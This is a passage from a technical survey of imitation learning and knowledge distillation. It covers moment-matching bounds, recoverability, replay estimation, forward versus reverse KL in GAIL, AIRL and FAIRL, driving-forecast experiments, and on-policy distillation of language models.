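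To see where the extra factor of H comes from, suppose a road runs beside a cliff, and a car that goes over stays at the bottom and loses 1 point per step. The human never goes over. The imitator goes over at the first of 100 steps in 10% of trips and otherwise drives perfectly, so it loses 10 points per trip on average. Reward matching gives a gap of 0.1, because the imitator spends 10% of its steps at the bottom and the human spends none there. Off-policy Q-value matching compares the policies only in states on the road, where they differ at one step in 100. Its gap is therefore at most 0.001, which might make the imitator seem nearly perfect.

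Reward matching has the best bound in the table but is harder to optimize. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions and 30 steps, the reward game requires searching about a billion trajectories. The Q-value games fix the states in advance, which leaves two options at each of 30 nodes, or 60 in total.

### Mistakes that the human could undo

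The recoverability constant u extends the u in DAgger's bound from costs to test functions. It is the most that one action can change any function's expected future total if the demonstrator acts from then on. Suppose a car drifts onto the shoulder and a human driver could steer it back at the next step. The mistake then affects about one step, so u is about 1 and on-policy Q-value matching has a loss of order εH. If the car goes over the cliff, no driver can bring it back, so u is about H and the bound grows to εH². The cliff example attains this bound. With u = H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10.

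Recoverability depends on the test functions as well as on the demonstrator. If driving on the shoulder scratches the car, the mistake is recoverable for a function that records the car's position, since its value returns to normal at the next step, but not for one that records whether the car has a scratch, which stays at 1 for the rest of the trip.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that access to the demonstrator cannot remove the problem. If a mistake is irreversible, an error rate of κ in a single state can cause a loss of order κH², even if the demonstrator will label any state. Suppose the imitator has one chance in 1,000 of going over the cliff at each step. Over 100 steps, it goes over in 9.5% of trips and loses 4.8 points on average. To keep the loss below 0.1, its error rate must be below about one in 50,000. The bound for reward matching has no u, but the imitator still has to reach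 the same tiny error rate before the gap becomes small.

### The guarantee for an unrealizable demonstrator

Swamy and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator, so the best possible gap is zero. If the class does not, even the best imitator in it usually has some gap Δ. Suppose the recordings give the demonstrator's average for every test function to within η. The policy with the smallest estimated gap then has a true gap of at most Δ + 2η, because the estimate can be off by η for that policy and by η for the best one. The approximation factor is therefore 1 if we measure error by the gap itself. For any reward in F, the loss over H steps is at most H(Δ + 2η).

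This guarantee does not cover rewards outside F, but Abbeel and Ng show that it degrades gradually if the features nearly capture the reward. If the reward differs from its approximation by the features by at most ρ in every state, the extra loss is at most 2ρ per step. This helps when an engineer has slightly misdescribed a preference, but not when the features omit a harm. In the driving example, suppose the only test function is the direction score (−1 for left, +1 for right, 0 for a crash). Among functions that are a multiple of this score plus a constant, the best approximation to the crash indicator is the constant ½, which is off by ½ everywhere. The bound then allows the imitator's crash rate to differ from the human's by up to 1, which permits any crash rate.

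The richest test class removes this worry at a price. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where F contains every bounded function of states and actions. The algorithm compares every pair of candidate policies and requires the visit frequencies of each. Its loss is at most

[3/(1 − γ)] × (smallest distance in the class) + data term,

where γ is the discount factor, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between visit frequencies, or twice the total variation. The winner can be up to twice as far from the best candidate as the best candidate is from the human. Adding the distance from the best candidate to the human gives the factor of 3. With an effective horizon of 100 and a best distance of 0.001, the loss could be 0.3 with unlimited data.

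As with the ρ-estimator, comparing every pair is infeasible for neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, any algorithm may need queries in proportion to the number of candidate policies, which can reach 2<sup>H</sup>. Their practical method adds an assumption about the policy class and searches locally, restarting the imitator from recorded states.

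For the on-policy Q-value game, the practical algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, DAeQuIL, pools the states that earlier imitators visited, as DAgger does. Its guarantee requires a policy that nearly matches the demonstrator in the states that any policy in the class might visit. Solving the game exactly requires only a policy that matches the demonstrator in the states it visits itself, but the imitator then has to collect new trajectories after every small update. In the example of Liu and colleagues with the policies Stay and Leave, Stay meets only the weaker condition, because it matches the human well in its own states but fails on the side street that only Leave often visits.

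Theory for offline methods is less developed when the imitator cannot match the expert exactly. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives guarantees for learning Q-values directly from expert data, but leaves open how best to define misspecification.

### Harms that matched averages miss

The game does not limit a harm that no test function detects, and training may even favor that harm, as it favors M when the direction score is the only test.

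Even when a test function depends on the relevant behavior, matching its average can also miss harm, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a human always stays 2 seconds behind the car ahead. An imitator that flips a coin before each trip and then stays either 0.2 or 3.8 seconds behind has the same average. Any reward that is linear in following time has the same average for both drivers, but the imitator tailgates in half of all trips. Adding the square of the following time to F would reveal the difference (it averages 4 for the human and 7.24 for the imitator), as would adding a function that counts times below 1 second.

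Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces mixtures of this form. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the individual policies and pick an acceptable one, which is how they chose their simulated drivers. Only the mixture has the human's averages, so matching no longer holds for the chosen policy.

Two policies can match on the average of every single-step function and still produce different trajectories. Suppose a human takes a small risk at a random 1% of steps, while an imitator takes the same risk at every step in 1% of trips and at no step in the rest. If the state does not record past risks, both take each action in each state equally often, so every single-step function has the same average for both. In a 100-step trip, the human takes ten or more risks about once in 13 million trips, and the imitator does so once in 100. If the risks are harmless one at a time but disastrous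 together, the imitator is far more dangerous. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a theorem that rules out this case for policies that depend only on the current state, because no two such policies have the same state-action frequencies. The problem can still arise for an imitator with memory, such as a mixture or a language model, if the functions being matched depend on less of the past than the imitator does.

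### Matching noisy averages

The 2021 bounds also assume that the engineer knows the demonstrator's averages. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the averages come from n recordings, plain moment matching can lose on the order of H/√n in a problem with only two states and two actions.

In that problem, the demonstrator always takes the same action, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability. The state then never changes, and each step in the good state earns 1 point. In a sample of 100 recordings, 55 could easily end in the bad state. Behavior cloning would copy the demonstrator's action and behave perfectly. A moment matcher that did the same would reach the bad state less often than the recordings do, so it sometimes takes the other action to get there more often. This creates a mismatch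 in actions at one step but removes a mismatch in states at all the later ones. Over 100 steps, the imitator loses about 5 points because it reproduces a chance imbalance in the recordings.

Behavior cloning's worst-case error is of order H²/n, when the imitator reaches states that no recording covers. This is consistent with the horizon-free result of Foster and colleagues, because here both the size of the policy class and the range of the total reward grow with H.

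Replay estimation combines the two methods:

1. Split the recordings in half, and train a clone on the first half.
2. Give each state a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which is high where the clone probably acts as the demonstrator would.
3. Run the clone many times in a simulator.
4. Estimate the demonstrator's averages from the simulated trips as long as every state so far has been reliable, and from the second half of the recordings otherwise.
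5. Match these averages.

In the two-state problem, the clone takes the right action each time, so thousands of simulated trips would bring the estimate close to 50–50 and remove the reason to deviate. In problems with few states, the loss is of order H<sup>3/2</sup>/n or H/√n, whichever is smaller, and no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The table gives these rates for H = 100, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of states.

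| Recordings | Behavior cloning | Plain moment matching | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The proofs assume that the class contains the demonstrator and that F contains the true reward. If the class does not contain the demonstrator, the repair could do harm. One practical version trains several clones and treats a state as reliable if they agree. In the driving example, every clone trained on enough data would become M, so they would agree completely. The simulated trips would then change the estimated crash rate from the human's 1%, which was correct in the recordings, to M's 30%.

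### Rich and narrow test classes

Making F larger extends the guarantee to more rewards, but it never reduces the best-in-class gap Δ and may increase it. In the driving example, Δ is zero if F contains only the crash indicator. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, Δ rises to 0.29, which is M's total variation distance, and M is the policy that attains it. The larger class covers harms that nobody has listed, but a bound of 0.29 on each of them is weak.

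A richer class also requires more data. A standard inequality bounds the error in estimating k averages between 0 and 1 from n recordings by √(log(2k/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Ziebart and colleagues note that this dependence on the number of features is only logarithmic. With 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.017 for ten test functions and 0.030 for a million, so an engineer can use a very long list of them. But a system with 10,000 possible state-action pairs has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible sets of pairs, and testing every set raises the bound to 0.59, which is almost uninformative for averages between 0 and 1.

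Ho and Ermon point out that with no restriction on F, training requires the imitator to match the recorded frequency of every state and action. In a large environment most of these frequencies are zero, so the imitator would have to avoid every situation that happens to be missing from the recordings. If F is too small, nothing guarantees that the imitator resembles the expert. GAIL is a compromise in which a penalty on the discriminator keeps the match from being exact.

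*Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) defends narrow classes of cost functions by arguing that the true cost usually depends on a few key properties whose relative importance is unknown. The weights allowed on these properties determine what counts as an error. If the weights can be positive or negative, the imitator must neither exceed nor fall short of the human on any property. If they must be nonnegative and add up to 1, the gap is the largest amount by which any single cost exceeds the human's level, so causing less harm than the human isn't penalized. An engineer could use this one-sided form for harms and two-sided tests for ordinary conduct.

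In their 2021 paper, Swamy and colleagues tried a narrow class on a simulated drone that has to fly through a forest. Like the racing driver, the operator swerves to both sides, so behavior cloning with a squared-error loss averages the swerves and flies into a tree. DAgger has the same flaw because it fits the same average in new states. DAeQuIL's tests used a warning that a crash is imminent and the size of the change in heading, regardless of direction. In the demonstrations, large heading changes accompany the warning, so the drone learned to swerve, and over ten trials it got much farther into the forest than DAgger did. Because the tests ignore direction, a drone that always swerved left could match them perfectly, which was acceptable to an operator who cared only about getting through.

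We cannot test for some known harms because the imitator's data lack the necessary information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that a learner cannot evaluate a test function that depends on context the learner never sees, and so cannot play the game directly. For example, an engineer may know that a car must obey a traffic officer's gestures, but cannot compute how often the car disobeys them if the sensor data do not show the gestures.

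## Experiments in simulated control and driving

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups compared these divergences on simulated robots and recorded driving, using policies that were small by current standards. The experiments show that a trained policy depends on the objective, how well the algorithm estimates it, and how easily the algorithm can reduce it. The theorems leave out the last two factors.

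### Comparing every policy

Ke and colleagues began with two problems small enough to check every available policy. One is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state. The demonstrator chooses actions *a* and *b* equally often and never chooses *c*. Policy A always chooses *a*, policy B always chooses *b*, and policy M chooses *a* and *b* with probability ε₀ each and *c* the rest of the time. The default value of ε₀ is 0.28, so M chooses *c* in 44% of cases. The divergences follow from these probabilities:

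| | A (or B) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Infinite | 0.58 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence select M, while reverse KL selects A or B.

Ke and colleagues call ε₀ control noise, but a higher value makes M better, and M copies the demonstrator exactly when ε₀ = 0.5. When they varied ε₀, forward KL strongly favored M, and reverse KL favored A except at high values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fell in between. By the formula, it switches from A to M at ε₀ = 0.25, so it favors M once M chooses *c* less than half the time. The bandit also makes reverse KL look better than it is, because the demonstrator never chooses *c*, which makes M's penalty infinite. In the earlier driving example, where the human crashed in 1% of trips, reverse KL could favor a policy that crashed in 19%.

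The other problem is a 3×3 grid with an undesirable center square. The demonstrator goes left or right from the start to get around the center. Noise affects both the choice of move and its result, so even a good policy sometimes strays from its route. The imitator picks one of four directions in each square, which gives at most 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. The researchers computed how often each policy takes each action in each square, then picked the policy with the smallest exact divergence. Minimizing reverse KL gave a policy that goes right at the start, while minimizing forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave one that goes up, into the center.

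These calculations confirm that the best policy under each objective can differ in the expected way, even without estimation or optimization error. They don't show that losing the left-hand route is harmless, because the problems penalize the center square but not dropping half of the demonstrator's behavior.

### Errors in estimating the divergence

In larger problems, an algorithm has to estimate the divergence from samples. Both KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are f-divergences, which average a convex function *f* of the ratio p/q over the imitator's behavior. Ke and colleagues compared estimated and exact values, focusing on the policies with the lowest estimates. The estimates were often far too low for forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and less so for reverse KL.

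They suggest that the cause is behavior the imitator never produces. Suppose the imitator is policy A and the algorithm knows the exact ratio p/q for every action it samples from A. It only samples *a*, where the ratio is 0.5.

| | Estimate from A's samples | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.35 | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The estimates for the first two miss the whole penalty for never choosing *b*. An algorithm that uses them could therefore drop human behavior even though its nominal objective rules this out. Behavior cloning avoids the problem because it averages its loss over recorded actions, and a recorded *b* would give A an infinite loss.

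The researchers then trained policies with policy gradient, which changes a policy in small steps toward actions that score well. Each bandit policy had one parameter and a softmax output, so it always gave *c* some probability.

| Training objective | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Reverse KL | 77% | 6% | 17% |

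Reverse KL concentrated on one of the demonstrator's actions, as expected, but the gain in safety was small. Compared with forward KL, it reduced the share of *c* by 5 percentage points and the share of *b* by 33. The limits of the policy class make this trade-off much worse than the exact comparison of A and M suggests.

Policies trained with reverse KL also tended to have a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than policies trained to minimize that divergence. Some of reverse KL's practical advantage may therefore come from easier optimization rather than a better definition of error.

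The estimates would be easier to make if the demonstrator could be asked to choose actions in the states the imitator reaches, because the state frequencies would cancel and leave only the ratio of action probabilities. Ke and colleagues bound the resulting reverse KL over H steps by H times a sum of errors, one of which is (1 + 1/p<sub>min</sub>)γ, where γ is the average error in the estimated ratio and p<sub>min</sub> is the smallest probability that the demonstrator gives to any action. If the demonstrator takes some action once in a million times, the bound multiplies the estimation error by about a million, so rare human actions are a problem here too, even when the human cooperates.

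### Matching states or changing the direction

In 2019, methods such as GAIL and AIRL were outperforming behavior cloning on simulated robots by a wide margin. They use a different divergence from behavior cloning and, unlike it, also match how often the demonstrator visits each state. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, the forward-KL counterpart of AIRL, to separate the effects of these two differences.

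They used reinforcement learning to train experts for four simulated robots, recorded 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations from each expert, and trained every imitator from three random starting points. The table shows average rewards with four demonstrations when the imitator always takes its most probable action.

| | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
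| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Behavior cloning and FAIRL both use forward KL, yet FAIRL does far better. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from matching the demonstrator's states. DAgger's results support this conclusion. DAgger uses forward KL between actions but trains in states that the imitator reaches. With the same expert data, it scored similarly to AIRL and FAIRL trained on 32 demonstrations.

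The difference between AIRL and FAIRL is much smaller. Any help reverse KL gives an imitator in avoiding poor actions should be easiest to see when the imitator samples its actions at random. In that setting, FAIRL had the higher average reward for all four robots and all three amounts of data. The researchers don't consider this ranking strong evidence, because in their experience either method can beat the other with enough tuning. They leave open whether mode-seeking objectives are better, since testing this would require experts with several distinct behaviors.

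FAIRL is also an imperfect stand-in for forward KL. Both methods train the imitator by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how often the demonstrator and the imitator take an action in a state. The following rewards come from their formulas, with an ideal discriminator:

| How often each takes the action | AIRL | GAIL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator 1,000 times as often | −6.9 | −6.9 | 0.007 |
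| Equally often | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Demonstrator 10 times as often | 2.3 | −0.10 | −23 |

AIRL and GAIL strongly penalize behavior that is much more common in the imitator than in the demonstrator, while FAIRL barely responds to it, which is the usual weakness of forward KL. The last row is stranger because FAIRL gives a reward of −23 for doing more of what the demonstrator does often, even though this can reduce forward KL. FAIRL's average reward equals minus the forward KL for the current policy, but a small step toward higher reward may not reduce forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the overall effect as covering the demonstrator's behavior from the outside inward.

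Papers disagree about which divergence AIRL minimizes. *f-IRL* (2020) lists it as an approximate method for minimizing forward KL between whole trajectories, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues derive its objective as reverse KL between visit frequencies. A comparison of the two algorithms is therefore weak evidence about the two directions of KL. The case for matching states is stronger because DAgger supports it independently.

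### Learning the divergence

If no fixed divergence is clearly best, an algorithm could search for a suitable one for each task. In *f-GAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) represented the function *f* with a neural network and trained it together with the discriminator. Each training step adjusts these two networks toward the f-divergence that is largest for the current imitator, then adjusts the imitator to reduce it.

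This rule doesn't identify a single divergence. Multiplying *f* by 10 gives another valid f-divergence that is ten times as large, so no f-divergence is the largest when the imitator is imperfect. The result of the search must therefore depend on the limits of the network and its training. Even so, the learned functions were consistent across different amounts of data, and similar tasks produced similar functions.

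The researchers tested f-GAIL on six control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. It matched or beat methods that use a fixed divergence in nearly every comparison. But two of those methods, AIRL and RKL-VIM (the method of Ke and colleagues), performed very differently even though both use reverse KL. The table gives average rewards for two of the tasks.

| | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL | Expert |
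|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 25 demonstrations | 4,340 | 4,501 | 2,952 | 4,445 | 4,501 |
| Walker, 4 demonstrations | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 | 5,657 |

AIRL and RKL-VIM use different bounds to estimate reverse KL. AIRL did much better than RKL-VIM on the half-cheetah and much worse on the walker. GAIL, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scored between them on both tasks, so the estimator can evidently matter more than the divergence. AIRL's poor result on the walker contrasts with the experiments of Ghasemipour and colleagues, where four demonstrations were enough for it to reach about 80% of DAgger's reward.

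Reward is a poor measure of how closely an imitator matches human behavior. An imitator could earn the expert's full reward with a gait the expert never uses, or with only one of several gaits the expert uses. The f-GAIL results show that a learned divergence can improve task performance, but not which behaviors the imitators added or dropped.

### Combining both directions for driving

Driving data come closer to the original problem, because the demonstrator is a person and several routes are often reasonable. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, trained models to forecast where a car will go next. They wanted forecasts that cover the routes people take but rarely run into obstacles. Their loss combines both directions:

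loss = −E<sub>p</sub>[log q(x)] − β E<sub>q</sub>[log p̃(x)],

where x is a path, p is the distribution of human paths, q is the model's, β sets the weight of the second term, and p̃ is a simple approximation of p.

The first term is the log loss of behavior cloning, so minimizing it minimizes forward KL. The second term penalizes a model for producing paths that p̃ considers unlikely. It equals the reverse KL from q to p̃ plus the entropy of q, so it favors narrow forecasts even more strongly than reverse KL does. A model trained on the second term alone would score best by always producing the single most probable path under p̃, and the first term prevents this collapse.

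The approximation p̃ stands in for the unknown human probabilities. Rhinehart and colleagues fit it first, then kept it fixed, and tried two versions. One is a bell curve around the recorded path, which amounts to penalizing the squared distance between forecast and recording. The other is a map of likely positions, based on camera images and laser scans, which gives roads high probability and visible obstacles low probability.

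They keep p̃ simple because a flexible estimate might give almost no probability to a region that few recordings pass through, and the model would then learn to avoid a legitimate route. But the simple map treats the positions at different times as independent, so a path that jumps back and forth between two lanes can score well as long as each position is on the road.

The main data set contains over 10,000 training examples from about three hours of mostly suburban driving in northern California. In the table, coverage is the average log density the model assigns to the recorded human path, and plausibility is the average log probability of the model's own paths under the map. Higher values are better for both. The linear model uses only the car's past movement, while the recurrent model, a neural network with memory, also uses the map of the surroundings.

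| Model | Coverage | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, β = 0 | 64.0 | −144.5 |
| Linear, β = 0.1 | 61.6 | −134.1 |
| Recurrent, β = 0 | 70.2 | −125.0 |
| Recurrent, β = 0.1 | 66.9 | −119.0 |
| Recurrent, with distance penalty | 65.1 | −124.8 |
| GAIL, standard training | 27.4 | −221.5 |
| GAIL, improved training | 45.6 | −152.1 |

Adding the reverse term to the recurrent model raised plausibility by 6 nats and lowered coverage by 3.3 nats. The drop in coverage means that the model's typical density for a recorded human path fell by a factor of about 27. The trade-off between covering human behavior and avoiding implausible behavior therefore appears in real driving data, and β controls it.

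The gain in plausibility is hard to interpret, because the same map is used both to train the model and to score its plausibility. The version with the distance penalty wasn't trained against the map, and its plausibility barely changed even though its coverage fell by 5 nats. Rhinehart and colleagues show scenes where the model without the reverse term predicts some paths that run into obvious obstacles and the model with it mostly avoids them, but they don't report a collision rate. No car followed the predicted paths, so the experiment doesn't measure how errors compound during driving.

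GAIL did badly on both measures, partly because of how it was trained. The two GAIL models in the table use a variant of the discriminator based on Wasserstein distance, another measure of how much distributions differ. The improved version also uses a known model of how the car moves, so training can compute the effect of each change directly instead of estimating it by trial and error. This alone raised plausibility by 69 nats, over ten times the effect of β on the recurrent model.

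### Richer policy classes

R2P2 can represent several routes even though each step adds only Gaussian noise. The noise at one step changes the car's position, and the network's next move depends on that position, so a small random difference early on can lead to a left turn or a right turn. Later diffusion and flow policies also turn noise into actions and can represent separate routes.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested how much this flexibility matters at a single intersection where the recorded driver turned left, turned right or went straight. A baseline limited to one bell curve at each time step scored about zero for coverage. With the forward term, the linear model scored 59 and the recurrent model 121. On average, the closest of the linear model's sampled paths was still far from the recording (a squared distance of 28.5), while the recurrent model's closest path was almost no distance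 from it. Forward KL covered all three routes well once the policy class could represent them.

On the California data, moving from the linear to the recurrent model at β = 0 improved coverage by 6.2 nats and plausibility by 19.5. No change in β produced a similar improvement, because changing β improves one score at the expense of the other. Some of the gain comes from information rather than flexibility, since the linear model receives no input about the road. Missing information and limited flexibility both make a human demonstrator unrealizable, and a more flexible network addresses only the limited flexibility.

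The trade-off between coverage and plausibility was smaller for the recurrent model but did not disappear. On KITTI, a smaller public driving data set, adding the reverse term to this model was hardly worthwhile, because it lowered coverage by 1.9 nats and raised plausibility by 0.8 nats, which is within the margin of error. The reverse term helped more with a weaker, simpler model that receives the map but not the car's past movement. That model lost the same amount of coverage but gained 12.3 nats of plausibility.

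Reverse KL does not always drop behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues specified by hand how often a system should visit each position, then used reverse KL to train policies to match this. A simulated point learned to trace complex patterns with several peaks, and a robot arm learned to push a block all around a target area without letting it leave. One policy can cover several peaks here because it can move between them during an episode. But a driver passes a given obstacle only once per trip, so an imitator can learn to pass it on both sides only by choosing differently on different trips.

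## Experiments with language models

Distillation is a useful test of unrealizable imitation because the student is usually much smaller than the teacher and often cannot match it however long it trains. The teacher's probabilities are also known, so researchers can calculate both KL divergences, which they cannot do for a person.

A teacher model is easier to learn from than a person. Its softmax gives every token some probability, so the reverse KL is always finite. It can score any text the student writes, and it normally sees the same prompt as the student, so it rarely has information the student lacks. But it is an imperfect copy of people, so a student that matched it exactly would inherit its errors.

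Two papers from 2024 shaped the field. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues trained students with reverse KL on text the students had generated. They argued that a small model should not use its capacity on the teacher's many unlikely variants. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, introduced generalized knowledge distillation, in which the engineer chooses the source of the text and the divergence separately. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have since reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

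### Teachers that the student can and cannot copy

In the clearest experiment on realizability, Zhang and colleagues trained a base model to imitate a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning. For two of the three tasks, they also used demonstrations that the student could not be expected to match.

| Task | Base model | Unrealizable source |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (combine given integers to reach a target) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ground-truth solutions |
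| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.2-3B, after practice on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

Supervised fine-tuning was enough on all three tasks when the teachers were realizable, and on-policy distillation added nothing. Fine-tuning fell well short with the unrealizable sources, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves over 95% of GSM8K problems. Training on GSM8K also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 2 points with the DeepSeek teacher and by at most 0.5 with the realizable one.

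These results show that fine-tuning has trouble with an unrealizable teacher. They don't show that on-policy distillation would have done better, because the experiment did not include on-policy distillation from the same unrealizable sources. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier papers for that claim. Comparisons of the two methods also change two things at once, because fine-tuning uses forward KL on the teacher's text and on-policy distillation uses reverse KL on the student's. The teachers also differ in more than realizability. A realizable teacher derived from the student's own base model probably writes in a style to which the student already assigns high probability, which makes its answers easier to learn from.

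### What recordings of an unrealizable teacher leave out

Zhang and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning can fail for lack of information, even when each response is a single action and errors cannot compound. In a version of their construction with numbers added, there are 100 equally common prompts. The teacher answers each prompt with 1 in 99.9% of cases and with another correct answer, either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt, in the other 0.1%. The student cannot give answer 1, so it has to pick 2 or 3 for each prompt, and only one of them is correct.

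In 10,000 recordings, about 90% of the prompts never appear with the alternative answer. The student can only guess on those, so it gets about 45% of all prompts wrong. In general, let C be the largest ratio of the best student's probability of a response to the teacher's. Here C is 1,000. Any method that learns from n recordings, with N candidate policies, has a worst-case shortfall of at least order C log N/n, capped at order 1. If the teacher is realizable and optimal, C is 1 and this obstacle disappears.

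A student that can query the teacher's probability of answer 2 needs only one query per prompt, because that probability is either 0.1% or zero. Reverse KL uses this information well, since it is 6.9 nats (log 1,000) for the correct choice and infinite for the wrong one. Forward KL is infinite for every student because none can give answer 1. A human teacher could not report a probability of 0.1%, but could say whether answer 2 is correct.

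The best student in this example always gives an answer that the teacher gives once in a thousand times. It solves every problem, which suits someone who wants correct answers, but it is a very poor imitator because its total variation distance from the teacher is 99.9%, close to the maximum of 100%.

### When imitation still earns a high reward

On-policy distillation can produce a successful student despite a large mismatch if the teacher's preferences line up with the reward in the right way. Zhang and colleagues call this misspecification–reward alignment. They write the teacher's score for a response, such as its log-probability, as

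score = α × reward + h + b,

where b depends only on the prompt and h contains all the teacher's other preferences, such as a preference for short answers. Consider every student whose average score is within ε of the highest in the class. If none of them gains more than δ from h compared with the student that has the highest reward, then each one's reward is within (ε + δ)/α of that student's. For example, if a correct answer adds 10 nats to the score and both ε and δ are 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

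The condition holds if h is small, or if the student cannot act on it. For instance, a teacher may prefer short solutions, while every student capable of solving the problem needs a long one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points (x, y) in a plane as actions and a reward of 1 if y is at least 0. The teacher's actions follow a normal distribution centered at (−2, 2), with variance 1 in each direction.

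| Students available | Best student's center | KL from teacher | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x fixed at 0, y free | (0, 2) | 2 nats | 0.977 |
| x and y must be equal | (0, 0) | 4 nats | 0.5 |

In the first row, the student's only error is in x, which doesn't affect the reward. In the second, it has to trade an error in x against an error in y. Forward and reverse KL are equal here because the distributions have the same variance, so minimizing forward KL would give the same students. The example illustrates the limits of the policy class and isn't evidence for either direction.

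The researchers tested the condition by repeating an experiment from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* by Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026). A student model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from one of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. Its average score on two years of the AIME mathematics competition rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math as the teacher and to 27.1% with DeepSeek's R1-Distill. The estimated bound on the shortfall was also much smaller for Skywork. But the estimate used 162 saved copies of the students from these same training runs, so it does not show that the bound could have identified the better teacher before training.

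### Similar scores, different behavior

A student model can score well and still behave very differently from its teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has nearly 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Each model wrote 840 solutions to AIME problems.

| Measure | Gap between teacher and student |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.5 points |
| Response length, in bins of 5,000 tokens (total variation) | 30.0% |
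| Responses containing "wait" | 29.1 points |
| Responses containing "thus" | 24.9 points |
| Responses containing "maybe" | 23.3 points |
| Responses containing "alternatively" | 6.2 points |

Each row gives a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two models' responses, since two different responses can have the same length or contain the same word. The researchers conclude that guarantees based on such distances are too pessimistic about accuracy. That is reasonable if the goal is accuracy, but accuracy is a misleading measure of how close the student stays to the demonstrator. It is one test function among many, and the student matches the demonstrator far better on accuracy than on most of the others in the table. Longer solutions and more frequent use of "wait" are harmless in themselves, but an equally large change in how often a model warns users or admits doubt would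 not affect an accuracy score either.

### Separating the direction of KL from the source of text

Piskorz and colleagues varied the direction of KL, the source of the text and the learning rate independently. They could use either direction with either source because they computed each divergence over the whole vocabulary. Their main students were 1-billion-parameter models and their teachers were 8-billion-parameter models, all from the Llama 3 family. The tasks were medical reasoning, science questions and Countdown.

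The source of the text made little difference to accuracy on these tasks, with a best average of 72% for the student's text and 73% for the teacher's. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting, whereas reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Damage to other abilities also depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, but at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points.

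The derivatives help explain why reverse KL is less stable. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, with the rest of both distributions on one other token. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the token's score is 0.1 and can never exceed 1. The derivative of reverse KL is 1.67 and keeps growing as the teacher's probability shrinks. Reverse KL is attractive for safety because it strongly penalizes things the teacher almost never does, but this penalty also produces large and uneven updates during training.

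On-policy text helped students solve harder versions of Countdown than they had trained on, with either direction of KL, although this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. When combined with reverse KL, on-policy text also reduced how much of the teacher's incidental style the students picked up. That may be welcome in a mathematics tutor, but it makes the imitation less complete in a system that is supposed to act like its demonstrator.

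Reverse KL does better in other comparisons. Song and Zheng describe matched mathematics experiments in which average accuracy was 2.45 points higher with reverse KL than with forward KL. When responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long, however, the students also became much less random and their answers grew far longer. Together, these studies don't show that either direction of KL is more accurate in general.

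### Coverage, randomness and diversity

Average accuracy cannot show whether a student has dropped some of its teacher's methods, so researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 16 the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%.

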